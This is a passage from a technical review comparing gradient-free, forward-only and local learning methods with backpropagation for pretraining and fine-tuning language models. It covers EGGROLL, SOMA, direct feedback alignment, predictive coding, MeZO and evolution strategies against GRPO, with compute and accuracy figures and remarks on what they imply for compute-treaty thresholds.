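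Larger populations also stopped helping when each update used too little text. In a second set of runs, Sarkar and colleagues varied the number of sequences per update from 4 to 1,024. With 4 sequences, populations of 262,144 and 1,048,576 gave nearly identical losses. They estimate that a population of N needs at least N/4,096 sequences per update to come close to its best result. The largest population would therefore need at least 256, but it had only 16 in the main experiment. The earlier version reached 3.41 with a population of 262,144, so the final fourfold increase in population coincided with an improvement of only 0.01.

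The gains were larger at smaller sizes, where Sarkar and colleagues reported a drop of 0.4 bits from an eightfold increase in population. They also credit Andreas Kirsch with noticing a log-linear relation between the loss and the number of integer operations. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, each further drop of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor. A line fitted to models this small and losses this high is a weak basis for predicting how much compute a capable model would need.

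### Comparisons at equal GPU time

In September 2026, Chaubard and colleagues published a replication of EGGROLL and compared it with other zeroth-order methods, using about the same GPU time for each. All the models had about 8.4 million parameters and learned to predict single bytes of FineWeb-Edu. The EGGROLL model used floating-point numbers instead of integers, a population of 1,048,576 and 256 sequences per update. The alternatives used the two-point method, averaged over 64 to 1,024 random directions. Chaubard and colleagues also tested their own design, SOMA, which splits the model into experts. Each expert trains alone on one cluster of similar documents. When in use, the model averages the predictions of the most relevant experts.

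| Method | Perturbed copies per update | Updates | GPU-hours | Test loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOMA, two experts | 128 per expert | 65,000 | 150 | 2.54 |
| Two-point, one model | 128 | 30,000 | 152 | 2.89 |
| Two-point, one model | 512 | 1,320 | 150 | 3.04 |
| Two-point, one model | 2,048 | 839 | 148 | 2.89 |
| EGGROLL, one model | 1,048,576 | 7,400 | 141 | 3.19 |

The replication confirms that EGGROLL can train a language model from random parameters and that the loss stays high. It also shows that pretraining doesn't require a population of a million. A model with floating-point weights learned from 128 copies per update and did better than EGGROLL with the same GPU time. This agrees with the theory, in which a larger population reduces the number of updates needed but not the total compute.

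The run with 2,048 copies needed fewer than half as many forward passes as the run with 128 to reach the same loss, but it took as much GPU time because its 32 GPUs had to combine their results before every update. EGGROLL may have been at a disadvantage, since the search for good optimizer settings covered only SOMA and the two-point method. In the two-point models, the output layer learned from its own exact gradient, which needs no backward pass through the rest of the network, and only the other layers learned from loss values.

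SOMA's advantage follows from the same variance formula. When several experts share one summed loss, perturbing one expert adds noise to the measurements for the others. An expert with its own loss has to search only its own parameters. For four experts with fixed weights, Chaubard and colleagues predicted that separate losses would reduce the squared error of the gradient estimate by a factor of 4.00, and they measured 4.02.

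Much better gradient estimates improved learning only modestly. With everything else equal, using separate losses lowered the test loss of the four experts by 0.05 bits per byte after 1,000 updates. After 4 million updates, the advantage from using separate losses for another 10,000 was about 0.00045 bits. Splitting the 8.4 million parameters among 256 experts made the estimates more than 100 times less noisy than for a single model, but two experts gave the lowest loss for a budget of 150 GPU-hours. Smaller experts are easier to train but can represent less, and each one sees only its own share of the text.

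No zeroth-order run came close to the loss that backpropagation reached. Backpropagation had brought the 8.3-million-parameter model to 1.47 bits per byte by 50 GPU-hours, while eight SOMA experts of about the same total size needed 700 GPU-hours to reach 2.47. SOMA therefore used at least 14 times as much GPU time to reach 2.47, and probably much more, because backpropagation must have passed that loss well before 50 GPU-hours. Even this minimum is approximate, because the hardware and training recipes differed. The longest run, with 256 experts, took 41,900 GPU-hours and ended at 2.42.

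Adding parameters brought little benefit either. A single model with only 41,000 parameters, whose output layer Chaubard and colleagues had trained beforehand and then froze, reached 2.65 bits per byte on the validation text after about 184 GPU-hours. The two-point model with 8.33 million parameters, about 200 times as many, reached 2.81 after 172 GPU-hours. The small model's forward passes take so little compute that it made more than a hundred times as many updates. The comparison therefore can't separate how much the higher dimension slows training from how much the bigger forward pass does, but an operator training a larger model would face both.

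### The largest models

The 256-expert run is also the largest in text and compute among the zeroth-order pretraining runs found so far that report a loss. Its corpus held 100 billion bytes, and each expert went through its share about 700 times, so together they read about 70 trillion bytes. They evaluated each byte 128 times, once for every perturbed copy. By the paper's formula, the run took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, a fourteenth of the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval. The resulting model has 8.4 million parameters and predicts text worse than one trained with backpropagation for 50 GPU-hours.

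Other researchers have tried larger models. In 2025, Nathan Allaire and colleagues studied the difficulty of zeroth-order pretraining in a 20-million-parameter model. In 2026, they pretrained GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, using KronZO, a method that builds its perturbations from smaller matrices. Chaubard and Kochenderfer had earlier written *Scaling recurrent neural networks to a billion parameters with zero-order optimization*. Chaubard and colleagues warn that losses from different datasets and evaluation methods can't be ranked against each other.

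*EA4LLM* (2025) covers the largest models. It reports that an evolution strategy with a population of 30 steadily lowered the loss of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and it calls the procedure pretraining. For 32 billion parameters, 30 directions give a squared alignment with the gradient of about one in a billion, so fast progress would require a very low effective dimension. A falling loss alone is not strong evidence of that, because a model that starts from random parameters can lower its loss considerably by learning which tokens are common, long before it learns how they fit together, and a model with earlier training can improve from a much better starting point. Such a run would be evidence that zeroth-order pretraining works at this scale only if it started from random parameters and ended at a loss near the one backpropagation reaches.

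## Experiments with forward-only and layer-by-layer learning

A zeroth-order method gets one number from each forward pass and uses it to update every parameter. Forward-only and layer-by-layer methods give each layer a richer signal, usually one number for each of its outputs. Researchers designed most of these methods to explain how a brain might learn without sending exact errors backwards, or to let all the layers of a network learn at the same time. Neither goal requires avoiding gradients, and most of the methods still compute them inside a layer or a block of layers.

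In backpropagation, a layer with input x updates its weights W using the matrix gxᵀ, where g is the error signal that has come down through all the later layers. The alternatives replace g with another vector, δ, that doesn't require the full descent, and then update the weights in the same way:

W ← W − ηδxᵀ

The matrix δxᵀ has one entry per weight, like the gradient, so devices that train copies of the model still need the all-reduce and the optimizer update. Only the chain of dependent steps from the last layer to the first disappears or gets shorter.

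### Forward-Forward

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that one pass runs on positive data and the other on negative data, and that each layer has its own objective, called its "goodness". In image classification, a positive example can be a picture with its correct label, and a negative example the same picture with a wrong label. Each layer adjusts its weights to raise its goodness on positive data and lower it on negative data.

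Goodness is the sum of the squares of the layer's outputs, G = Σhⱼ². If each active output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient of G with respect to the weights is 2hxᵀ, and the layer already has both h and x from the forward pass. In the simplest version, δ is proportional to −h on positive data and to h on negative data. The two forward passes take 4 operations per parameter and the two outer products take another 4, so a pair of examples takes 8, while backpropagation takes 6 for one example. Some later versions, including the one in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), don't need negative data.

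The same paper points out that Forward-Forward in effect fits a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, instead of one network with many. Early layers get no feedback from later ones, which may be why the method does poorly on hard tasks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning rules, gives 26.21% as the best Forward-Forward accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, reaches 76.21% with backpropagation. The networks and training recipes differ, so the learning rule may not account for the whole 50-point gap.

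### Direct feedback alignment

Arild Nøkland introduced direct feedback alignment (DFA) in 2016. After the forward pass, the device computes the error e at the output, which for a classifier is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It sends e straight to every layer through a matrix B of random numbers, which stays the same throughout training:

δ = (Be) ⊙ f′(a)

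Here, a is the layer's result before it applies its simple function f, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Where DFA uses Be, backpropagation uses the next layer's error multiplied by that layer's transposed weights. With DFA, no layer has to wait for another, so all can update as soon as the forward pass ends.

At the start of training, a random projection of the error has no particular relation to the gradient. Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* that the network's weights gradually align with the random matrices, so the updates come to approximate those of backpropagation. A small step lowers the loss only if the update lies within 90 degrees of the direction opposite the gradient. Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* that updates from fixed random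 matrices often fail to meet this condition in deep networks.

DFA loses some accuracy even in small networks. Caillon and colleagues trained a network with three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It reached 51.3% accuracy with DFA and 54.1% with backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a small convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every part of an image, reached 34.5% with DFA and 44.2% with backpropagation.

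### The gap in language models

Filipovich and colleagues measured whether the gap narrows or widens as language models grow, which a comparison at one size can't show. They trained Transformers with 57 to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of English web text, using both backpropagation and DFA, and tuned the optimizer settings separately for each method. By the rule of 6, the largest run with backpropagation took about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, just under a hundredth of the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval.

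For each method, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each compute budget C. The loss was proportional to C^(−0.071) with backpropagation and to C^(−0.040) with DFA, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 15% with backpropagation and 9% with DFA. When they trained only the last block and left the others at their random starting values, the exponent was −0.019, which means ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 4%. DFA did better than this baseline, so its updates to the earlier blocks were useful.

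The exponents also imply that, to match backpropagation's loss, DFA's compute must grow in proportion to backpropagation's compute raised to the power 0.071/0.040, or about 1.8. Each tenfold increase in backpropagation's compute therefore corresponds to a sixtyfold increase for DFA, so the compute penalty grows about sixfold.

The published fit cannot be used to calculate the size of the penalty at a given compute budget. At one petaflop-day, roughly the compute of the largest run, the printed formula and constants give DFA the lower loss, which contradicts the plotted results. The sixfold growth is also uncertain outside the measured range, because the largest model was only about nine times the size of the smallest.

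Filipovich and colleagues made assumptions that favoured direct feedback alignment (DFA). They counted 4 operations per parameter per token, although their implementation needed about 6. Correcting this would multiply DFA's compute by 1.5 at every budget and leave the scaling exponent unchanged. They also tried an optimistic count of 2 operations, leaving out the feedback and the updates as if a separate optical processor handled them. DFA still performed worse than backpropagation at every budget.

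Their implementation needed 6 operations because it kept much of the backward pass. Applying random feedback to every layer worked poorly, especially in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. They therefore sent the feedback only to the top of each Transformer block and used backpropagation inside the block. The last block trained exactly as it would with backpropagation. The training was also data-parallel, so the 16 to 32 GPUs still had to combine gradients. Calling such a run "training without backpropagation" would mislead an inspector about what the chips were doing.

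Filipovich and colleagues acknowledge that new techniques might improve DFA and that backpropagation has benefited from decades of tuning. They didn't test layers with their own local losses. Their result is strong evidence against DFA as an efficient way to pretrain language models, but it doesn't establish a similar trend for every layer-by-layer method.

### Better feedback and the size of the modules

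Several recent methods are designed to make the feedback resemble the true gradient more closely. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nonlinear version of DFA (NDFA) to address a weakness of fixed matrices. A fixed matrix always gives the same feedback for the same output error, even though a layer's effect on the output depends on the network's current activity.

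NDFA attaches a small two-layer network to each hidden layer or module (a group of consecutive layers). The attached network learns to predict the correct label from the output of that layer or module, and its derivative converts the main network's output error into a signal for the layers below. This removes the long backward pass through the whole main network, but NDFA still needs some short backward passes because the attached networks learn from gradients of their own losses.

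Lin and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet using a 32-layer image network (ResNet-32) and a small Transformer for images (ViT-Tiny):

| Network | Backpropagation | DFA, three modules | NDFA, three modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 69.22% | 44.20% | 61.28% |
| ViT-Tiny | 73.58% | 0.72% | 66.27% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, so the small Transformer learned almost nothing with ordinary DFA. NDFA did much better, coming within 7 to 8 points of backpropagation. But it still ran a backward pass within each of the three modules, and each module was about a third of the network.

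Dividing a network into more modules shortens these backward passes, but in these experiments it also lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 scored 67.98% with backpropagation. NDFA reached 55.38% with four modules and 50.45% with sixteen, which Lin and colleagues call the layer-wise setting. Ordinary DFA fell from 27.17% to 15.24% with the same change.

Lin and colleagues also report that NDFA cut the backward computation time for ResNet-32 from 3.45 to 0.78 milliseconds per update. For NDFA, they counted only the slowest hidden layer, as if all the layers ran in parallel. The reduction therefore shows a shorter wait between the forward pass and the update on suitable hardware, but it is weak evidence of any change in total gradient computation.

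Caillon and colleagues' method, GrAPE, uses forward-mode derivatives to estimate how each layer affects the output, then adjusts the feedback matrices towards these estimates. On the small convolutional network for CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from DFA's 34.5% to 38.0%, still 6 points below backpropagation. They also report training deeper image networks and Transformers, and say that GrAPE closes a large fraction of the gap. Most updates avoid a full backward pass, but for very deep networks they occasionally run one ordinary backpropagation step on a single batch to keep training from drifting, and their Transformers still need backpropagation inside the attention blocks.

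The feedback methods with the best ImageNet scores keep even more of backpropagation. One of them, Weight Mirror, trains separate feedback weights until they match the forward ones. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.4% with this method and 22.9% with backpropagation. Weight Mirror is interesting as a model of the brain because the feedback path doesn't need to copy the forward weights. But the errors still travel down one layer at a time, as Caillon and colleagues point out, so the method has a full-length backward pass.

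### Many small losses

Forward-mode gradients have high variance when every weight in a network is perturbed at once. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022), by Mengye Ren and colleagues, reduces the number of perturbed dimensions.

The method perturbs a layer's outputs instead of its weights. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs per example has 67 million weights, so the method perturbs far fewer values. The device draws a random direction u for the outputs, measures the slope s of the loss along u, and sets δ = su. It then multiplies δ by the layer's input to get an update for all 67 million weights. The variance of this update still grows with the total number of outputs in the network.

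Ren and colleagues therefore also divide the network into small parts, each with its own loss, so that each slope depends on relatively few outputs. They use separate losses for blocks of layers, patches of the image and groups of outputs, and one of their larger networks has about 250,000 losses. With an architecture designed for local learning, they match backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, they claim to improve significantly on earlier methods without backpropagation, but not to match backpropagation.

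Researchers can also use local losses to help choose the perturbations. *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?* takes its directions from the gradients of small auxiliary networks, which are much closer to the true gradient than random directions are. Caillon and colleagues observe that training those networks requires backpropagation.

*NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) also removes the need for a forward pass through the whole network during training. The method borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It represents the correct label as a vector u and adds a different amount of noise to it for each block. Each block receives the image x and a noisy label z, and learns to recover the clean label by reducing the squared error |û(x, z) − u|², where û(x, z) is the block's prediction. The training program can compute any block's noisy input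 directly from the correct label, without running the earlier blocks. After training, the blocks run in sequence, starting from pure noise and gradually removing it.

The subtitle of *NoProp* describes training without "full" back-propagation. The method still needs a backward pass inside each block, because a block contains several layers and learns from the gradient of its own error. Li, Teh and Pascanu report that NoProp performs significantly better than earlier methods without backpropagation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These benchmarks contain only tiny images, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

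### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, each layer tries to predict the activity of the next. Let hₗ be the activity of layer l, let Wₗ be its weights, and let εₗ = hₗ − f(Wₗhₗ₋₁) be the error in the prediction it receives. One update has three steps:

1. The device fixes the activity of the first layer at the input and that of the last layer at the correct answer.
2. It adjusts the activities in between, over many rounds, to reduce the total squared error ½Σ|εₗ|². If we leave out the slope of f, each round moves hₗ in the direction −εₗ + Wₗ₊₁ᵀεₗ₊₁.
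3. It updates the weights of each layer with δ = −εₗ and x = hₗ₋₁.

Researchers call the rule local because each layer uses information only from itself and its neighbours. But Wₗ₊₁ᵀεₗ₊₁ is the same kind of product that backpropagation uses to send an error down one layer. Backpropagation computes it once per layer for each update, while predictive coding computes it in every round. If the activities start from an ordinary forward pass, the only error at first is at the output, and it takes at least one round per layer to reach the bottom of the network. Predictive coding therefore replaces one backward pass with many partial ones. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, a version that reproduces backpropagation's gradients needs about 100 times as much compute as backpropagation.

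Predictive coding had particular difficulty with deep networks because training became unstable. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, addressed this by setting the scale of the layers according to the network's width and depth. They trained residual networks of up to 128 layers, in which each layer adds its result to its input. They report competitive performance with little tuning, but only on simple classification tasks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, describes it as a first step towards more complex architectures. Al Mubasher and Awad found no predictive-coding results on the full ImageNet or on language modelling.

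Their survey reaches a similar conclusion about local learning in general. They define a strictly local rule as one that sends no error signal through the network in any form, which excludes DFA and Weight Mirror. As of August 2026, they knew of no such rule that matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet, or on a GPT-class language model with comparable compute.

One possible reason is that researchers have spent far more effort on backpropagation and designed their hardware around it. Al Mubasher and Awad note that current chips favour large, dense matrix operations over the sparse, independent updates of some local rules. Different hardware might therefore run local learning more efficiently, but it would not by itself give an early layer better information about what the later layers need.

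### Counting all the computation

Training without a backward pass can use fewer resources per update and still use more over the whole run. In *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation*, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) compared the total resources used by forward-mode gradients and zeroth-order methods with those used by backpropagation with checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. They presented a revised version at ICML as *Memory Savings at What Cost?* (2026). Many earlier studies had compared the alternatives only with ordinary backpropagation, which uses much more memory than the checkpointed version.

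The main experiments fine-tuned pretrained models. For Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, Panchal and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices of rank one. They chose such small matrices to help the alternatives, whose variance grows with the number of trained parameters. The task in the table below was to sort news articles into four categories, and the model scored 23.5% on it before fine-tuning.

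| Method | Trillion operations per update | Updates until convergence | Total compute, backpropagation = 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | 434 | 1,500 | 1 | 94.2% |
| Zeroth-order, one direction | 289 | 8,700 | 3.85 | 73.6% |
| Zeroth-order, ten directions | 2,887 | 8,400 | 37.2 | 86.7% |
| Forward-mode, one direction | 432 | 4,800 | 3.18 | 80.5% |
| Forward-mode, ten directions | 4,320 | 9,600 | 63.6 | 86.2% |

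A zeroth-order update with one direction took a third less computation than a backpropagation update, but the run needed almost six times as many updates. Using ten directions improved accuracy, but it took ten times as much computation per update and didn't greatly reduce the number of updates.

The ratios in the table understate how much more compute the alternatives need than backpropagation, because each run stopped when its own accuracy levelled off. The zeroth-order run with one direction used 3.85 times as much compute as backpropagation but reached only 73.6% accuracy, compared with 94.2%. Backpropagation must have passed 73.6% before its run ended, so the ratio for reaching that accuracy was at least 3.85 and probably higher. None of the alternatives reached 94.2%, so the experiment gives no ratio for that accuracy.

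Inefficient software might explain part of the result, since developers have optimized backpropagation for longer. Panchal and colleagues checked this for forward mode by writing their own implementation and using it to train a 25,348-parameter network on an artificial regression task. Their version cut the time per update from 5.54 to 3.99 milliseconds. Training still took nine times as long as with backpropagation and ended with a squared error of 1.75, compared with 0.0424. In this test, at least, most of the disadvantage came from the algorithm rather than the software.

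They also found that forward-mode gradients work badly with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. On a set of mathematics problems, the measured slopes stayed between −50 and 50 with plain gradient descent but became 8 to 10 times as large with AdamW. Adam's running averages carry an unusually large slope into later updates, and the resulting weight changes can produce still larger slopes. Some runs broke down completely. Plain gradient descent avoided this instability, but it doesn't rescale the steps as Adam does.

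In further tests on language models with 110 million to 13 billion parameters, Panchal and colleagues found that both forward-mode and zeroth-order training fell further behind backpropagation as the models got larger. The trend was clearest among the smaller models (110 to 355 million parameters).

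## Experiments that adjust models already trained

Methods without a backward pass do far better when they start from an already trained model. Researchers have used them to tune models with up to 66 billion parameters, and on some tasks the results match those of backpropagation. These methods need much more compute than backpropagation in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples with correct answers. The difference is much smaller in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

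### MeZO and its successors

MeZO, the two-point method that Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023, saves memory by storing the seed of the random number generator instead of the random direction z. Because z has as many entries as the model has parameters, storing it would raise memory use to twice that of inference. The device generates the same z from the seed each time it changes the parameters. It adds εz for the first forward pass, subtracts 2εz for the second, adds εz to restore the original values and then applies the update.

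MeZO stores no gradient, running averages or intermediate results for a backward pass, so it needs only as much memory as inference. On one NVIDIA A100 chip with 80 GB of memory, Malladi and colleagues could tune a model with 30 billion parameters using MeZO, but only one with 2.7 billion using backpropagation with Adam. For OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model from Meta, ordinary fine-tuning took 12 times as much memory as MeZO.

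The tests of MeZO used OPT-13B, with 1,000 training examples for each of 11 tasks. On seven tasks, the best version of MeZO beat fine-tuning with Adam or came within one percentage point of it. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the score rose from 46.2 before tuning to 84.7 with MeZO, compared with 84.9 with Adam. MeZO did worse on CommitmentBank, a test of judging whether a text implies a given claim, where it scored 69.6 and Adam 83.9.

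MeZO took 20,000 steps in these experiments and Adam took 625. A MeZO step takes two thirds as much arithmetic as a backpropagation step, so with equal batches MeZO would do about 21 times as much arithmetic in total. For RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million parameters, MeZO took 100,000 steps and Adam took 1,000, so MeZO would do about 67 times as much.

Despite this, MeZO used half as many GPU-hours as Adam on a 30-billion-parameter model. It took 32 times as many steps, but each step ran 7.74 times as fast on an eighth as many GPUs, and so used about 62 times fewer GPU-hours. Malladi and colleagues say that this advantage depends heavily on the implementation, and their version of backpropagation did not use checkpointing. Panchal and colleagues did use checkpointing, so their comparison is a fairer test of compute, and it clearly favoured backpropagation.

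Later methods need fewer forward passes. *FZOO* (2025) reports that MeZO usually takes tens of times more steps than methods with a backward pass. FZOO tests several perturbations together and sets the step size from the spread of their losses. It needs a third as many forward passes as MeZO on average, and an eighteenth as many for RoBERTa-large. If the 18-fold reduction applied to the runs above, the ratio of 67 would fall to about 4. *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Gautam, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that periodically computes a more accurate gradient estimate and uses it to correct the noisy ones. This method often passes MeZO's best accuracy in half the GPU-hours, and it doesn't need the task-specific prompts that MeZO relied on.

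### Evolution strategies instead of reinforcement learning

MeZO can also train directly on accuracy, which has no useful gradient because a small change in the parameters usually doesn't change which answers are correct. Developers normally handle such goals with reinforcement learning. A common method for reasoning tasks is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program checks them and assigns rewards. The device subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then uses backpropagation to make the tokens of better answers more likely and those of worse answers less likely. PPO, an older method, usually compares each reward with a prediction from a second model.

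An evolution strategy needs only the rewards. Each perturbed copy answers the questions, and its average reward becomes its score. The device standardizes the scores across the population to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies the usual update with a single step size α in place of η/σ.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to tune every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used a population of 30, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, it can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

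| Model | Accuracy before tuning | PPO | GRPO, better of two group sizes | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
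| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All the methods had the same total number of sample evaluations, with each sample being one Countdown question. In most cases, the evolution strategy needed less than 20% of these evaluations to match the reinforcement learning methods. Giving each method the same number of evaluations also allows reinforcement learning more computation, because it runs backward passes as well. Qiu and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning run but used the same settings for all the evolution strategy runs.

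Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the advantage in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, which used the same evolution strategy code but a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 53.0% with the evolution strategy and 56.4% with GRPO. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 15.2% with the evolution strategy and 37.6% with GRPO. For the Llama model, the two teams' evolution strategy results differ by less than two points, but Abdi and colleagues' GRPO result is more than twice that of Qiu and colleagues. Much of the advantage that Qiu and colleagues found for this model may therefore come from a weak GRPO baseline.

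On three sets of mathematics problems, Abdi and colleagues found the two methods within about four points of each other, with GRPO usually ahead. Qiu and colleagues also make a more modest claim in the version of their paper presented at ICML in 2026, calling their mathematics results "competitive" with strong reinforcement learning baselines. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) weight each question according to its difficulty and bring selected questions back during training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, their method averaged 73.53% over five models, compared with 73.26% for GRPO and 72.07% for a plain evolution strategy. Differences this small suggest that the methods perform about equally well on such tasks.

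### EGGROLL and GRPO in the same amount of time

Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on Countdown using RWKV-7, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran each method three times on one GPU, for the same amount of time. EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy with 618 updates, while GRPO reached 23% with 915.

EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers in parallel and GRPO only 64, because GRPO needs memory for its backward pass and optimizer. If every update used one full batch, EGGROLL learned from about 630,000 answers and GRPO from about 59,000. The experiment shows that EGGROLL used this GPU more effectively, but not that it learned more from each answer.

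The choice of model also helped. RWKV keeps a fixed-size summary of the text it has read, but a Transformer stores data for every token, which leaves less memory for additional answers. With Qwen models, which are Transformers, Sarkar and colleagues report performance similar to GRPO's.

They also tuned a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model on harder mathematics problems, using 32 GPUs for 12 hours. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 and from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025, an American competition for high-school students. They did not compare these results with GRPO because they considered it infeasible at this size, given Adam's memory needs. At the earlier figure of 16 bytes per parameter, training this model with Adam takes about 224 GB. That is too much for one GPU but well within the combined memory of 32, so an operator could probably have run GRPO by splitting the 224 GB across them.

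### Why the compute penalty is smaller

In supervised training, a text of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 correct answers, one for each next token, and backpropagation uses all of them to compute a full gradient. An evolution strategy reduces the same text to one score per copy of the model, which loses most of that information. In reinforcement learning, a solution of 1,000 tokens may earn only a mark of right or wrong. GRPO estimates its gradient from many such marks, so its estimate is also noisy and based on very little information.

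Qiu and colleagues argue that GRPO's estimate may even be noisier than theirs. GRPO samples every token from the model's probabilities, so a long answer contains many random choices, and GRPO can't identify which of them earned the reward. Their perturbed copies always pick the most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the perturbation and the method doesn't have to assign credit to individual tokens.

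Both methods also have to generate the answers. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts 8 operations per parameter for every token of a GRPO answer: 2 for the model's forward pass, 2 for a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and 4 for the backward pass. An evolution strategy needs only the 2 for the model's forward pass. With the same amount of arithmetic, it can therefore have 32 copies of the model each answer every question in a batch, while GRPO generates 8 answers to each question.

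They used this count to compare the methods at equal compute after two passes through GSM8K's training problems:

| Model | GSM8K, one attempt: before / GRPO / ES | Six tasks, at least one of 32 attempts correct: before / GRPO / ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 70.3% / 78.1% / 73.2% | 80.2% / 79.9% / 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 77.7% / 84.7% / 81.6% | 78.6% / 77.0% / 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 91.8% / 92.3% / 91.0% | 83.0% / 81.5% / 83.1% |

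Models trained with GRPO were better at answering correctly on the first attempt. For the smallest model, GRPO added 7.8 points, compared with 2.9 for the evolution strategy, so the evolution strategy would need more compute to match GRPO on this measure. The evolution strategy did better when models had 32 attempts, because GRPO tends to make a model's answers more alike. The better method depends on whether the user can use several attempts, for example by checking them automatically.

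Counting operations also understates the time spent on generation. Generation accounts for a quarter of the operations in this count but can take most of the running time, because producing text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. An evolution strategy that generates four times as many answers could therefore take longer than GRPO for the same number of operations, unless it uses the memory it saves to generate more answers at once. EGGROLL did this on the RWKV model. Sun and colleagues likewise report that their method took less time than GRPO, even when GRPO trained only small added matrices.

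### Why a few copies can be enough

A population of 30 seems far too small for a model with billions of parameters, because nearly all of the update is noise. The effective-dimension argument is one possible explanation for why it can still work, since noise does little harm where the loss is flat. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that low dimensionality may be the reason, but leave the question to future work.

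The perturbed copies don't even have to be better than the original. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, describe runs in which every copy scores worse than the model it came from, yet that model keeps improving. A short calculation shows how this can happen. For small perturbations, the score of copy i is approximately

F(θ) + σg·zᵢ − ½σ²zᵢᵀHzᵢ

where g is the gradient of the score and H describes how sharply the score falls away on either side. The last term lowers every copy's score. It adds up contributions from many directions, so it comes out nearly the same for each copy. With an effective dimension of 1,000, its standard deviation is at most about 4.5% of its average. Standardizing the scores removes the part that all copies share and leaves mostly the differences in g·zᵢ, which show the direction of improvement. Suppose the original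 model answers 60% of the questions correctly and its copies answer between 50% and 54%. The update still moves towards the copies that scored 54%.

A pretrained model also needs to learn relatively little. Before any tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in Ba and colleagues' study solved 70.3% of the GSM8K test problems on one attempt and 96.4% at least once in 32 attempts. It could already produce most of the solutions, and tuning only had to make them more likely.

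Tuning a trained model can take very little information, as the small size of MeZO's records shows. The original weights, a seed and the slope measured at each step are enough to reconstruct the tuned model, without the training data or any forward passes. At two bytes per slope, the slopes from 20,000 steps take up about 40 KB, even for a model with 66 billion parameters. If someone ran the same 20,000 steps from random parameters, everything the model learned from its training text would have to fit into those 40 KB, roughly the size of 7,000 words of plain text. No language model could learn vocabulary, grammar and facts about the world from so little information. Pretraining from scores alone therefore needs either large populations or a very large number of updates. The small models that Chaubard and colleagues pretrained with 128 copies still predicted text poorly after 30,000 updates,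 while the already trained Qwen model that Abdi and colleagues tuned with 30 copies was close to its best Countdown result after about 200.

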